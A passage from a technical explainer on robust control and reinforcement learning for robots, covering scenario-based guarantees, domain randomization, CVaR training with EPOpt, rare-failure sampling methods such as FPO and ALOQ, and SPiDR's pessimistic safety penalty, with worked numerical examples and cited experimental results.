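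The formula does not depend on the number of uncertain parameters because of convexity. In a convex problem with d variables, at most d of the sampled models determine the solution, and removing any other model leaves it unchanged. The remaining models act as a test that the controller has passed. If the controller were fixed before sampling, 270 models without a violation would be enough in the same example. The example needs 643 because the sample is used for design as well as for testing.

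Campi and colleagues applied the method to a compensator that cancels a measured disturbance. The compensator had two adjustable numbers, so d was 3, and with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰ they needed 5,206 models. The design kept the output variance below 1.16 on all of them. On the nominal model it left a variance of about 0.12, while a design for that model alone would have left none.

The bound can be much higher than the actual violation probability. In the 2004 paper, Calafiore and Campi designed a stabilising controller with six variables from 5,170 sampled models, enough to guarantee a violation probability of at most 1%. A test on six million new models gave an estimate of 0.00115%, nearly 900 times lower. The constraint was also stricter than stability, because it required a single energy-like function to prove that every model was stable.

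The scenario guarantee limits how many models have a cost above h, but not how far above h those costs can be. The cut-off q in the last section has the same gap. The guarantee also requires convexity, which neural-network policies and even some linear designs lack. ε is a share of P, so a 5% limit means 5% of real machines only if P describes them correctly. Campi and colleagues accept that P sometimes expresses only the relative importance a designer attaches to different models.

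### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Critics often say that robust control gives up too much ordinary performance for its guarantees. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* describes robust control methods as frequently overconservative because of their pessimistic formulation. Robust control researchers reply that a worst-case guarantee is only as loose as the uncertainty set it covers.

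For the controller with γ = 40, for example, the small-gain argument guaranteed stability only up to a = 1.075, although the true limit was 1.269. The guarantee was loose because z included control effort with a weight of 1,000, so the guarantee also had to cover large errors in the strength of the input. If only a is uncertain, the designer can measure the amplification from w to x alone, which is 4.56. The small-gain argument then covers any increase in a of less than 1/4.56 = 0.219, which gives the true limit. Both calculations use the same controller and machine, so all of the looseness came from the description of the uncertainty.

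However, an accurate set can be too hard to compute with, and Fujinami and colleagues suggest that worst-case methods might not scale well to complex nonlinear systems. Even with an accurate set, protecting rare machines can still worsen performance on others. In the earlier example, U was exactly the interval that a came from, yet the minimax design's cost at a = 1.05 was more than twice that of the design made for that value.

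Calafiore and Campi write that even when the exact worst-case problem is solvable, accepting a small risk of violating the constraints can improve performance, sometimes significantly, on all the machines that still meet them. In the example with a between 0.9 and 1.2, several hundred random draws would almost always include a value very close to 1.2, so the scenario design would be nearly the same as the minimax one. To gain much performance, the designer would have to draw far fewer models or discard the most extreme ones, and accept a weaker guarantee.

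## What does domain randomization optimise, and why is it so widely used?

Domain randomization optimises the average-case objective, and it is popular largely because it needs no new algorithm. Designers add random parameters to the simulator and leave the rest of the training software unchanged.

### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps:

- draw simulator parameters ξ from P, separately for each of N runs,
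- run the current policy once on each of the N models,
- estimate from each run how a small change in the policy's weights θ would change the return, and
- average the N estimates and move θ a small distance in that direction.

The probability of a complete run shows why this works. It is the product of P(ξ), the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability of each action, and the simulator's probability of each next state given ξ. Only the policy's probabilities depend on θ. In the gradient of the logarithm, all the other terms vanish, which leaves the same policy-gradient formula as for a single model. The average over runs,

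ĝ = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ Gᵢₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ),

where i numbers the runs, therefore has the expected value ∇E[ J(π, ξ) ]. The procedure is stochastic gradient ascent on the average-case objective: each step is noisy but correct on average. For a neural network it may still end at a local optimum, although stronger results exist for linear systems.

A designer can also treat ξ as a hidden part of the simulator's starting state. The whole family then becomes a single environment with a random start, which standard algorithms already handle. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2018) trained a robot hand this way in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, reusing the company's software for a video-game system without modification. A pool of 384 machines, each with 16 processor cores, generated about two years of simulated experience per hour. Adding machines to such a system is easy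 because each can draw its parameters independently. *Isaac Gym* (2021) moved the physics simulation onto graphics processors and reproduced the hand task there, also with randomization.

A worst-case designer has to find the least favourable ξ for the current policy, and search again as the policy changes. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) varied 95 parameters. Testing every combination of their highest and lowest values would take 2⁹⁵, or about 4 × 10²⁸, tests.

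Noise makes the search for the worst model even harder. Suppose 100 models have the same expected return, and the designer estimates each return from one run with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.5 below the true value on average, so the designer trains on the unluckiest run. The mean of the 100 estimates is unbiased and has a standard deviation of 0.1.

Randomization slows training because differences between models add to the noise in the gradient and the policy has more to learn. To reduce the noise, Peng and colleagues gave the true ξ to the value function but not to the policy. The value function estimates the expected return from each state, which helps the algorithm evaluate the policy's actions. The robot uses only the policy, so the value function can rely on information available only in simulation. Training can still take much longer. To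 reach the same performance, Andrychowicz and colleagues needed about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of computing) without randomization and about 100 years (50 hours) with it.

### From camera images to a robot hand

An early success was in vision rather than physics. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table from simulated images. They varied the textures, lighting and camera position, and added up to ten distracting objects. The network was trained to minimise its average squared error over these scenes. Its error on real images was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation, and a robot using its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. The textures were deliberately unrealistic, and accuracy dropped considerably when training used fewer than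 1,000 of them.

Peng and colleagues applied the idea to the simulator's physics. A seven-joint Fetch robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the damping of each joint, the puck's mass and friction, the table's height, the time between actions and the level of sensor noise. They did little to calibrate the simulator. A policy with memory, trained only in simulation, succeeded in 89% of 28 trials on the real arm, while a memoryless policy trained without randomization failed in all 10 trials. When they attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid, the policy with memory still succeeded in 91% of trials.

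They also trained policies with some parameters fixed. Success on the robot fell to 29% with a fixed time between actions and to 25% without sensor noise, but only to 64% with fixed arm masses. Each figure comes from 12 to 22 trials, so the exact values are uncertain, but timing and noise seem to have mattered at least as much as mass on this robot.

The OpenAI hand had a harder task. It had to turn a block to one target orientation after another until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successes. The policy trained with all the randomizations had a median of 13 successes on the real hand. The median fell to 2 without the variations in physical parameters, and to 0 without any randomization. It was also 2 without simulated effects such as action delays and slack in the motors. Even the best of these policies did much worse on the real hand than in simulation, where its median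 was 50.

The result also depended on the particular hardware. When *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) retested the same policy on a changed robot, the mean fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0. By then, OpenAI had begun widening the randomization ranges automatically instead of setting them by hand.

### What designers vary now

In his 2026 lecture notes, Lee lists common choices in robotics:

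- mass, inertia and centre of mass,
- friction and other contact properties,
- motor strength and delay,
- sensor bias, noise and delay, and
- outside disturbances.

For legged robots, he suggests starting on level ground at modest speeds and later adding uneven terrain, pushes and more varied starting poses. For manipulation, the later stages add clutter and a wider variety of objects.

The 2017 and 2018 experiments already randomized most of the physical quantities on this list, and later projects have reused some of the ranges. *Sequential Dexterity* (2023), which chains several hand skills into longer tasks, used several of the same ranges as OpenAI's robot hand project.

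| Quantity | Peng and colleagues | Andrychowicz and colleagues | *Sequential Dexterity* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of robot parts | 0.25 to 4 × default | 0.5 to 1.5 × default | 0.5 to 1.5 × default |
| Mass of object | 0.1 to 0.4 kg | 0.5 to 1.5 × default | 0.5 to 1.5 × default |
| Friction | 0.1 to 5 (puck) | 0.7 to 1.3 × default | 0.7 to 1.3 × (robot), 0.5 to 1.5 × (object) |
| Size of object | fixed | 0.95 to 1.05 × default | 0.95 to 1.05 × default |

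Lee advises designers to measure the important dynamics first and randomise only what remains uncertain. A policy trained on widely different models may favour actions that are safe on all of them, and so behave too cautiously even on the nominal robot.

### Why memory matters

That caution comes partly from what the policy can observe. If two models need different actions in the same state, a policy that sees only the current state has to compromise, while one with memory can infer which model it is running in.

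The linear example with a between 0.9 and 1.2 shows the benefit of knowing a. With a single gain for all models, the lowest average cost was 224 and the lowest worst-case cost was 443, but no gain achieved both. A controller that knew a could use the best gain for each value, from 0.005 at a = 0.9 to 0.369 at a = 1.2. Its average cost would be 152 and its worst-case cost 443. Because this controller is best on every model, it minimises the average, the CVaR and the worst-case cost at once.

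The controller can estimate a from its own history, since x(t+1) − u(t) equals a·x(t) plus noise. After 100 steps with the average-case gain, a least-squares estimate typically has an error of about 0.06 if a = 1.05 and about 0.03 if a = 1.2. The error is smaller in the second, more dangerous case because the deviations are larger. A long-run average cost ignores any finite learning period, so an adaptive controller can approach costs of 152 and 443 without knowing a in advance.

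Peng and colleagues compared policies with and without memory on the pushing task. Their recurrent policy used an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which carries an internal summary of the past from one step to the next. A feedforward network has no such summary, but one version received the last eight states and actions, about a third of a second of history, as extra inputs.

| Policy | Randomised training | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Robot trials |
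|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | yes | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Feedforward with short history | yes | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Feedforward | yes | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Feedforward | no | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization made the largest difference, raising the memoryless policy's success rate on the robot from 0% to 67%. The LSTM's advantage is less certain, because that 67% is only 8 successes in 12 trials.

The difference was larger on the OpenAI hand, where the LSTM policy had a median of 13 successes and two feedforward versions had medians of 3 and 3.5. The two kinds of network did equally well in simulation without randomization, so the task did not require memory. After five seconds of simulated handling, the LSTM's internal state could be used to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. The network had therefore picked up information about the parameters without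 being trained to estimate them. Memory can also help a policy cope with noisy and delayed measurements, which the randomised training also included, so identifying the model may not explain the whole advantage.

Some later methods train the estimate explicitly. In Rapid Motor Adaptation, an expert policy receives the hidden parameters during training, and a second network learns to estimate them from the history. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) adds a similar estimator to an algorithm that learns its own model of the environment, and reports a 41% higher average reward over five simulated tasks. Nearly three fifths of the gain over the original algorithm came from two tasks in which the goal depended on the hidden parameter, such as moving heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right, which no policy can do reliably without inferring the mass.

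### A guarantee for policies with memory

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove that an average-case policy with memory can come close to the best possible return on the real machine. They define the sim-to-real gap as

(return of the best policy for the real machine) − (return of the trained policy on the real machine).

They assume that the real machine is one of the simulated models, and that training draws these models with equal probability and finds the policy with the highest average return among all policies that can use the full history. They also assume that on every model, some policy can get from any state to any other within D steps on average.

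Suppose there are M models and some policy, however impractical, has a gap of at most C on every model. The trained policy has the highest average return, so its average gap is also at most C, and its gaps add up to at most MC. Since no gap can be negative, no single gap can exceed MC. Maximising the average therefore gives a guarantee for every model, including the worst, but the guarantee is weaker by a factor of M.

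It remains to show that a policy with a small C exists, and this requires memory. If every pair of models differs clearly in at least one state and action, the policy can try those actions, rule out the wrong models and then behave optimally. For a run of H steps, the trained policy's gap then grows only as a power of log H. If some models are too similar to tell apart, the gap is at most of the order of

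D · √( M³ H log(MH) ).

Ignoring the logarithm, the loss per step shrinks as 1/√H, so making the run four times as long halves it. Chen and colleagues also show that for any policy there is a family on which the gap grows at least as fast as √H. A policy without memory can have a loss that grows in proportion to H, because it makes the same compromise at every step.

For continuous parameters, the probability of drawing a model close to the real one replaces 1/M. If ten parameters are drawn independently and uniformly, and "close" means that each falls within an interval covering a tenth of its range, that probability is 10⁻¹⁰ and the bound is far too loose to be useful. Ignoring unimportant parameters when defining closeness would help, but the theorem is still more useful for explaining why adaptation can work than for predicting how well a robot with 95 uncertain parameters will perform.

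### The cost of the first moments

Adaptation removes part of the conflict between average and worst-case performance, but the policy has to act before it has learned which model it is running on. This early period may hardly matter over a long run, but it can be a large share of the total in a short task, and Peng and colleagues' training runs lasted only about four seconds. If the parameters drift, the policy has to keep learning. Some models also give worse results than others no matter how accurately the policy identifies them, which is why the worst cost in the linear example stays at 443.

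Early mistakes are especially serious if they are irreversible. Chen and colleagues exclude such mistakes by assuming that the policy can always return to any state, and they show that without this assumption the gap can grow in proportion to H. The assumption fails for a hopper whose run ends when it falls, and for a hand that drops its block. Andrychowicz and colleagues saw the real hand drop objects shortly after the start of some trials, and suggest that the policy may have misidentified some aspect of its environment.

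The choice of objective still matters in this early phase. Suppose a hopper has a light torso in 99% of models and a heavy one in the rest. A fast start earns 30 more than a cautious one if the torso is light, but causes an immediate fall and earns 2,500 less if it is heavy. Averaged over all the models, the fast start gains 29.7 from the light torsos and loses 25 from the heavy ones, so the average-case policy chooses it, while the minimax policy starts cautiously. Memory does not help with this choice, because the hopper has to take its first step before it has any evidence about its torso.

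## Why can a policy with a high average return still fail badly in rare conditions?

A hopper that starts fast can have the best average return even though it falls whenever its torso is heavy, because heavy torsos are rare. Average-case training can produce such a policy for several reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. The risky policy may really have the best average, training may include too few runs under the rare condition, or the reward may penalize failure too little.

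### When the risky policy has the best average

Suppose a robot has to cross ground that is ordinary in 90% of runs, slippery in 9% and icy in 1%. The designer has three policies to choose from and knows the expected return of each on every surface.

| Policy | Ordinary | Slippery | Ice | Average | Average over worst 10% | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 60 | −500 | 90.4 | 4 | −500 |
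| Careful | 80 | 70 | −50 | 77.8 | 58 | −50 |
| Cautious | 40 | 40 | 30 | 39.9 | 39 | 30 |

The average-case designer chooses Fast, the CVaR designer with ε = 0.1 chooses Careful, and the minimax designer chooses Cautious. Careful has the highest CVaR for any ε from about 4% to 37%, so the CVaR designer would make the same choice anywhere in that range.

Over 100 typical runs, Fast earns 1,800 more than Careful on ordinary ground, 90 less on slippery ground and 450 less on ice. It is the right choice for anyone who cares only about the total. If slippery ground stays at 9% and ice replaces ordinary ground, the averages for a probability p of ice are

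Fast: 96.4 − 600p, Careful: 79.1 − 130p.

The two average returns are equal at p = 17.3/470, or about 3.7%, so a designer who maximizes average return keeps Fast until ice is nearly four times as common. With ice at 1%, Fast's return on ice would have to fall below −1,760 before Careful had the better average. A designer who finds the crashes unacceptable has to change the objective or the reward, because longer training would only produce Fast more reliably.

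### When training rarely includes the condition

Now suppose ice occurs in one run in 1,000 and Fast's return on an icy run is −50,000. With slippery ground still at 9%, Fast averages 46 and Careful 79, so even the average-case designer should choose Careful. However, a batch of 240 runs has about a 79% chance (0.999²⁴⁰) of containing no ice, and in such batches Fast appears to average about 96.

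The policy gradient is still correct on average, because the rare batches contain enormous losses. But some policy-gradient methods, such as trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), limit how much one batch can change the policy, so one batch that includes a crash may not undo the effect of four batches that reward speed.

When rare conditions do appear, they also make the estimates noisy. In the original example, where ice occurs in 1% of runs and gives a return of −500, Fast's returns have a standard deviation of 60, and the icy runs account for 95% of the variance.

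*Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2016) reports this failure in training on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to reach towards a target, and some angles of its first joint carried a 5% risk of breaking the joint, which incurred a large penalty. TRPO and a simpler policy-gradient method both solved the task when the joint could not break. When it could, both quickly settled on poor policies and had not recovered after 2,000 updates of five runs each. With five runs per update, even a policy that always used the risky angles would break the joint in only 23% of updates. In a second task, the arm was sometimes close to a wall, and TRPO settled on a policy with a relatively high probability of hitting it.

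### When the reward makes a failure look cheap

In many simulated tasks, such as the hopper, a policy that falls loses only the reward for the rest of the run. The return doesn't include the cost of repairing a real robot.

If all returns lie within a range of width R, a condition with probability p can change the average by at most pR. For R = 3,000 and p = 0.001, that is 3 points. A gain of about 3 points (0.1% of R) across the other conditions can therefore outweigh even the worst failure under that one.

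Linear quadratic problems are different because their costs have no upper limit, and the average is infinite unless the controller stabilises almost every model. Fujinami and colleagues therefore interpret domain randomization for these systems as requiring the loop to be stable with high probability over the sampled region. This protection is weaker in a simulator, where runs are short and a small unstable region may never be sampled. For example, the controller designed for a = 1.01 is unstable when the true a is 1.05, but the deviation takes more than 90 steps to double.

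The designer can add an explicit penalty for failure, but a large penalty makes the sampling problem worse because the average then depends more on a few runs that training seldom includes. Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to walk towards a cliff whose position varied from run to run. The reward rose with each step closer to the edge but was −5,000 for a fall. Over ten repetitions, ordinary average-case training ended with a median expected return of −136, while another method reached 442. When the researchers changed the reward for a fall to 0, ordinary training became far more stable.

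### Training on rare conditions more often

A simulator lets the designer choose the conditions, so training can include ice more often than it would naturally occur. Importance sampling draws ξ from a different distribution Q and multiplies each result by P(ξ)/Q(ξ), which leaves the expected value unchanged, but a poor choice of Q can increase the noise. For Fast in the table, drawing ice in 5% of runs instead of 1% reduces the standard deviation of a weighted return from 60 to 45. Drawing it in half of the runs raises the standard deviation to 102, because each run without ice then has a weight of nearly 2.

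OFFER, which Ciosek and Whiteson introduced in 2017, adjusts the sampling distribution during training to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. Paul and colleagues argue that the distribution with the least variance may not be the one that helps the policy learn fastest. They add that OFFER's estimates can become unstable if the variable whose distribution it adjusts affects anything after the initial state.

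Such instability can arise when chance events need reweighting at every step. The weights multiply, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the variance grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if the squared weight averages 1.05 at each of 100 independent steps, the squared total weight averages 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, while the total weight still averages 1.

ALOQ, the method in Paul and colleagues' robot-arm study, avoids these weights. It fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process, which predicts the return from the policy and ξ and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. ALOQ uses the predictions to choose a promising policy, then simulates it under the ξ that would most reduce the uncertainty about its average return. It weights the predicted returns by P, so the objective stays the same however often it simulates ice.

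In another arm experiment, too much torque could break a joint, and the joint's friction was uncertain. Paul and colleagues compared three policies on 1,000 values of friction:

- The ALOQ policy had an average cost of 19.8, and 0.2% of its runs were very costly.
- A variant that drew friction at random had an average cost of 26.0, and 5.5% of its runs were very costly.
- A policy designed for the single most probable friction had an average cost of 28.8, and 4.2% of its runs were very costly.

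The ALOQ policy and the random-draw variant had the same average-case objective, so better sampling alone prevented most of the failures. The policy designed for one friction value had 67% of its runs in the lowest-cost category, slightly more than ALOQ's 61%.

Another ALOQ experiment used a six-legged robot in which four of the legs could each be intact, shortened or missing, which gives 81 configurations. ALOQ found a gait with a much higher expected reward than the random-draw variant did. In a version with damage only to the rear legs, the gait also performed well on the real robot. A gait chosen in advance is useful here because the robot has to walk on its damaged legs before it can learn to compensate for them.

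ALOQ works only for policies with few adjustable numbers, and the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of simulated runs. Fingerprint policy optimisation (FPO) extends the idea to neural networks. Before each policy update, it chooses the distribution of ξ that it predicts will lead to the best average return after the update. The prediction uses a "fingerprint" of the policy, a short summary of the states it visits or the actions it takes. FPO then measures the new policy's return under the true distribution P and uses the result to improve its next prediction.

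Paul and colleagues tested FPO on the cliff task and on two simulated robots with neural-network policies. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, had a target speed of 2 in 98% of runs and a target of 4, with a large bonus, in the other 2%. The four-legged ant had a 5% risk of damage at speeds above 2, and any damage brought a large penalty and ended the run. The table gives median expected returns over ten repetitions.

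| Conditions used in training | Cliff | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the true distribution | −136 | 1,071 | −1,669 |
| All included, weighted by true probability | not reported | 2,796 | 273 |
| Drawn from a random distribution at each update | 359 | 2,133 | 576 |
| Chosen by FPO | 442 | 5,464 | 674 |

OFFER could run only on the half-cheetah, where its median of 1,097 was barely better than that of ordinary training. EPOpt, which trains on the worst runs of each batch, had a median of −1,607 on the ant. EPOpt draws its runs from the true distribution, so they rarely include the damage it is meant to guard against.

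The second row of the table shows that missing samples are only part of the problem. That method includes the rare condition in every update, with the right weight, and still does worse than FPO. This is probably because a condition with a small weight has little influence early in training, when the policy may settle into behaviour that ignores it. FPO gave such conditions much more influence by raising the probability of the half-cheetah's bonus from 2% to around 60%, and the ant's risk of damage from 5% to around 50%.

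On the ant, fixing the risk of damage at a value between 30% and 70% eventually worked as well as FPO, though training was slower at first. This probably worked because staying below a speed of 2 is sensible whether the risk is 5% or 50%. On the three surfaces, by contrast, Fast has the best average return when the probability of ice is 1%, and Careful has the best when it is 10%. Oversampling ice without correcting for it would therefore produce the wrong policy for a designer who wants the best average return.

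### Searching for failures in a finished policy

Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company for which one car crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of driving. To be reasonably confident that the crash rate is low enough, the company would have to test its car for at least 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, it would need about 300 million miles without a crash.

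They instead trained a second network to predict the probability f(x) that the policy fails from starting condition x. A good policy fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used data from earlier in training, when the policy failed more often. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed.

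"Rigorous Agent Evaluation" (Uesato et al.) tested five policies on each of two simulated tasks, driving a car without hitting a wall and keeping a humanoid robot on its feet. Random testing took a median of 1,000 runs to find a failure for the car and 110,000 for the humanoid, while a search that chose starting conditions likely to cause failure took 5 and 33. The humanoid policy had trained for 300,000 runs, but random testing would have needed about 330,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

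The predictor can also help estimate the failure rate. The best sampling distribution is proportional to P(x)·√f(x), where f is the true failure probability, and each result must be weighted to correct for sampling risky conditions more often. An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate noisier but not biased, as long as no condition that can cause a failure has a predicted risk of zero. But if the predicted risk is nearly zero where the policy does fail, a limited test will probably miss those failures and underestimate the rate. The method therefore depends on the weaker policies failing in similar ways to the final one.

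Uesato and colleagues varied the shape of the track and the humanoid's starting pose. A designer could search over mass and friction in the same way, since ξ can be treated as a hidden part of the starting state.

### A separate limit on failures

With a single reward, a policy can make up for crashes by being faster elsewhere. A designer can prevent this by giving failures a separate safety cost and maximising the return subject to a limit d on the expected safety cost. If Fast crashes on every icy run and Careful never crashes, limiting crashes to 0.5% of runs rules out Fast, however high its return on ordinary ground.

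The limit still applies to an average over simulated models, which may underestimate the risk on the real machine. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the most rewarding action leads to a hazard with probability ½ + δ in every simulated model and ½ + 2δ on the real machine. With δ = 0.1, a policy can exactly meet a limit of 60% in simulation and have a 70% risk in reality. Because all the simulated models are identical, neither CVaR nor a worst case over them would reveal the problem.

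SPiDR, short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization", adds a penalty wherever the simulated models disagree. At each training step, it gives the current state and action to n simulated models and compares the next states they predict. The disagreement v is the variance of these predictions, summed over the state variables, and the safety cost becomes

c(s, a) + λ·v(s, a),

where λ sets the degree of caution. The rest of domain randomization stays the same, apart from needing an algorithm that can handle a constraint.

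In the linear example with *a* uniform between 0.9 and 1.2, the disagreement is 0.0075x², ignoring noise. It grows with the deviation from the target, so the policy has an incentive to stay near it, where the models agree.

The guarantee comes from a bound on the real safety cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL/(1 − γ)) · average of D.

D is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, which measures how far the simulated states would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. L is an upper bound on how quickly the expected future safety cost can change with the state. If the penalty at every step is at least γL/(1 − γ) times the largest D for any simulated model, a policy that meets the safety limit with the penalty included also meets it on the real machine. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so even small errors in the simulator can matter.

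The designer can't calculate D without data from the real machine, so SPiDR uses λv instead. As and colleagues show that this substitution can work with a suitable λ, provided that the real machine is close to the simulated family and the models' predictions always differ by some minimum amount. If every model leaves out the same delay, their predictions may be similar but wrong, and increasing λ won't help. The comparison can also miss rare conditions. If 1% of the simulated models are icy, a random set of eight includes an icy one only about 8% of the time. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the expected safety cost over many runs, not the cost of each run.

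Tests by As and colleagues compared SPiDR with domain randomization on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The car's safety cost was based on collisions and leaving the track area, and the Go1's was the number of steps on which a joint entered the outer quarter of its range. SPiDR kept the safety cost within the limit on both machines. Domain randomization, given the same limit, met it in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality. SPiDR also achieved a higher return on the car, because it drove more slowly and avoided overshooting the target. The two methods performed about equally well on the Go1.

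Simpler precautions did not work as well on the car. Lowering the limit during training, even to zero, reduced the real safety cost but not enough, partly because the training algorithm couldn't meet a limit of zero. In simulation, domain randomization was still unsafe after the range of a throttle parameter was widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

The results depend on λ, which the researchers adjusted using the real robots. They start with a large value and lower it until the safety cost approaches the limit. They report that the first deployment is already safe if the initial value is large enough, but the designer has to judge how large that is from knowledge of the simulator.

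They ran five trials on the car and ten trials of each policy on the Go1. These are enough to show a large difference in typical safety cost, but too few to measure how often rare failures happen. A policy that never falls in ten trials could still have a true fall rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

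## How does training on the worst fraction of simulated models work?

Like domain randomization, EPOpt draws models and runs the policy on them, but it updates the policy only on the runs with the lowest returns. Rajeswaran and colleagues used this method to approximate the CVaR objective without searching for a worst model.

### One update of the policy

In the hopper experiments, each update had five steps:

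- draw 240 models ξ from the training distribution P,
- run the current policy once on each model,
- find the return q that a fraction ε of the runs do not exceed,
- keep only those runs, which leaves 24 when ε = 0.1, and
- apply an ordinary policy-gradient update to the runs that remain.

When ε = 1, the procedure keeps every run and is domain randomization. Rajeswaran and colleagues used TRPO for the last step, but other policy-gradient methods that learn from batches of runs would also work.

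Training lasted 200 updates, or 48,000 simulated runs. The first 100 updates always used ε = 1, because learning was unstable when a small ε applied from the start. Early in training, the policy falls over on almost every model, so its worst 24 runs are nearly all falls and contain hardly any actions worth repeating. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest that this limits the early exploration a policy needs to find good behaviour.

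### Why the cut-off appears in the gradient

The ordinary policy gradient gives the wrong answer if the designer simply applies it to the worst runs. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the correct formula for the average over the worst fraction ε of runs:

∇CVaR = E[ (R − q) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) | R ≤ q ],

where R is the return of a run and the gradients are with respect to the policy's weights θ.

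The gradient for the tail subtracts q from each return, and in general no other constant gives the right result. In the ordinary gradient, the designer can subtract any constant from the returns without changing the expected result, because the probabilities of all possible runs always add up to 1. This constant is called a baseline and serves only to reduce noise. The tail is different because its boundary moves with the policy. If a change in θ makes a bad run with return R slightly more likely, the tail holds more than a fraction ε of the probability, so an equal amount has to leave at its upper edge, where the return is q. The tail gains R and loses q, so the net effect is R − q.

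Tamar and colleagues illustrate the error with normally distributed returns with mean θ and variance 1, using ε = 0.5. Raising θ shifts every return by the same amount, so the true gradient is 1. Without the baseline, the update makes any run with a positive return more likely, even a bad one, and the gradient estimate is 1 − 0.80θ on average. (The published example has the opposite sign in front of θ, which appears to be a slip.) Once θ exceeds 1.25, the average estimate is negative and the update makes the policy worse.

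This matters for the hopper, which earns a positive return before it falls. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a policy for 100 updates with ε = 1 and a baseline, then switched to ε = 0.1 and removed the baseline, and performance fell very quickly.

EPOpt's baseline, however, is an estimate of the return still to come at each point in a run. It is fitted only to the selected runs, so it lies near the average of the tail instead of at its upper edge, q. EPOpt therefore makes the better runs among the 24 more likely, while the exact formula would make none of them more likely. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023) describes this as accepting a biased gradient in return for less noise. In the normal example with ε = 0.1, using the tail average as the baseline shrinks the expected gradient to 17% of its correct size. The gradient still points the right way in that example,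 and TRPO sets the length of its steps separately, so the harm may be small. But Tamar and colleagues' example shows that a wrong baseline can also reverse the gradient's direction.

### How much the hopper gained

Rajeswaran and colleagues trained policies with eight values of ε on simulated models that varied in torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. They compared these policies with one trained only on the model with the average parameters.

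| ε in the last 100 updates | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average case) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
| 0.75 | 3,133 | 1,005 | 1,516 | 2,187 | 3,363 |
| 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 |
| 0.4 | 3,126 | 1,013 | 1,241 | 3,114 | 3,412 |
| 0.3 | 3,121 | 1,461 | 1,635 | 3,251 | 3,395 |
| 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 |
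| 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
| 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |
| Single model | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |

If a return below 2,500 again counts as a failure, the single-model policy failed in more than half of the tests, the average-case policy in more than a quarter, and the policy trained with ε = 0.1 in between 5% and 10%. The 10th-percentile return more than doubled, from 1,354 to 2,848, while the mean return fell by 5%.

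The hardest models improved much less. The 5th percentile rose from 1,198 to 1,618, and a run that scores 1,618 still ends in a fall. Values of ε between 0.4 and 0.75 gave a lower 5th percentile than ε = 1 did, although they put more emphasis on bad runs. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.05 lowered both the mean and the 10th percentile. The table doesn't include the spread over repeated training runs, so some of these irregularities may be due to chance.

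The mean for ε = 1 is also hard to reconcile with the percentiles in its row. For the mean to be 3,224, the best tenth of the tests would have to average more than 5,100, but the 90th percentile was only 3,604. The rows for 0.75 and 0.5 have the same problem. If the best tenth averaged about 3,650, the mean for ε = 1 could be no higher than about 3,080, and the policy with ε = 0.1 would have lost almost no average performance. The 5% loss from robust training is therefore doubtful, and the percentiles are probably more reliable than the means.

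The tests used a grid of parameter values rather than draws from P. If the grid was evenly spaced between the training limits, mass and friction were both more than one standard deviation from their means in a quarter of the tests, compared with 8% of the draws in training. Such a grid favours policies trained with a small ε, and its worst tenth of tests is not the same as the worst tenth in the CVaR objective.

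### A mass that never varied in training

When training kept the torso mass at 6 and varied only the other three parameters, the policy with ε = 0.1 still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training also varied the mass. Rajeswaran and colleagues compared this policy with one trained on a single model, but not with an average-case policy trained on the same three varied parameters, so the test can't separate the effect of selecting the worst runs from the effect of varying the models.

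### Moving the training distribution towards the real machine

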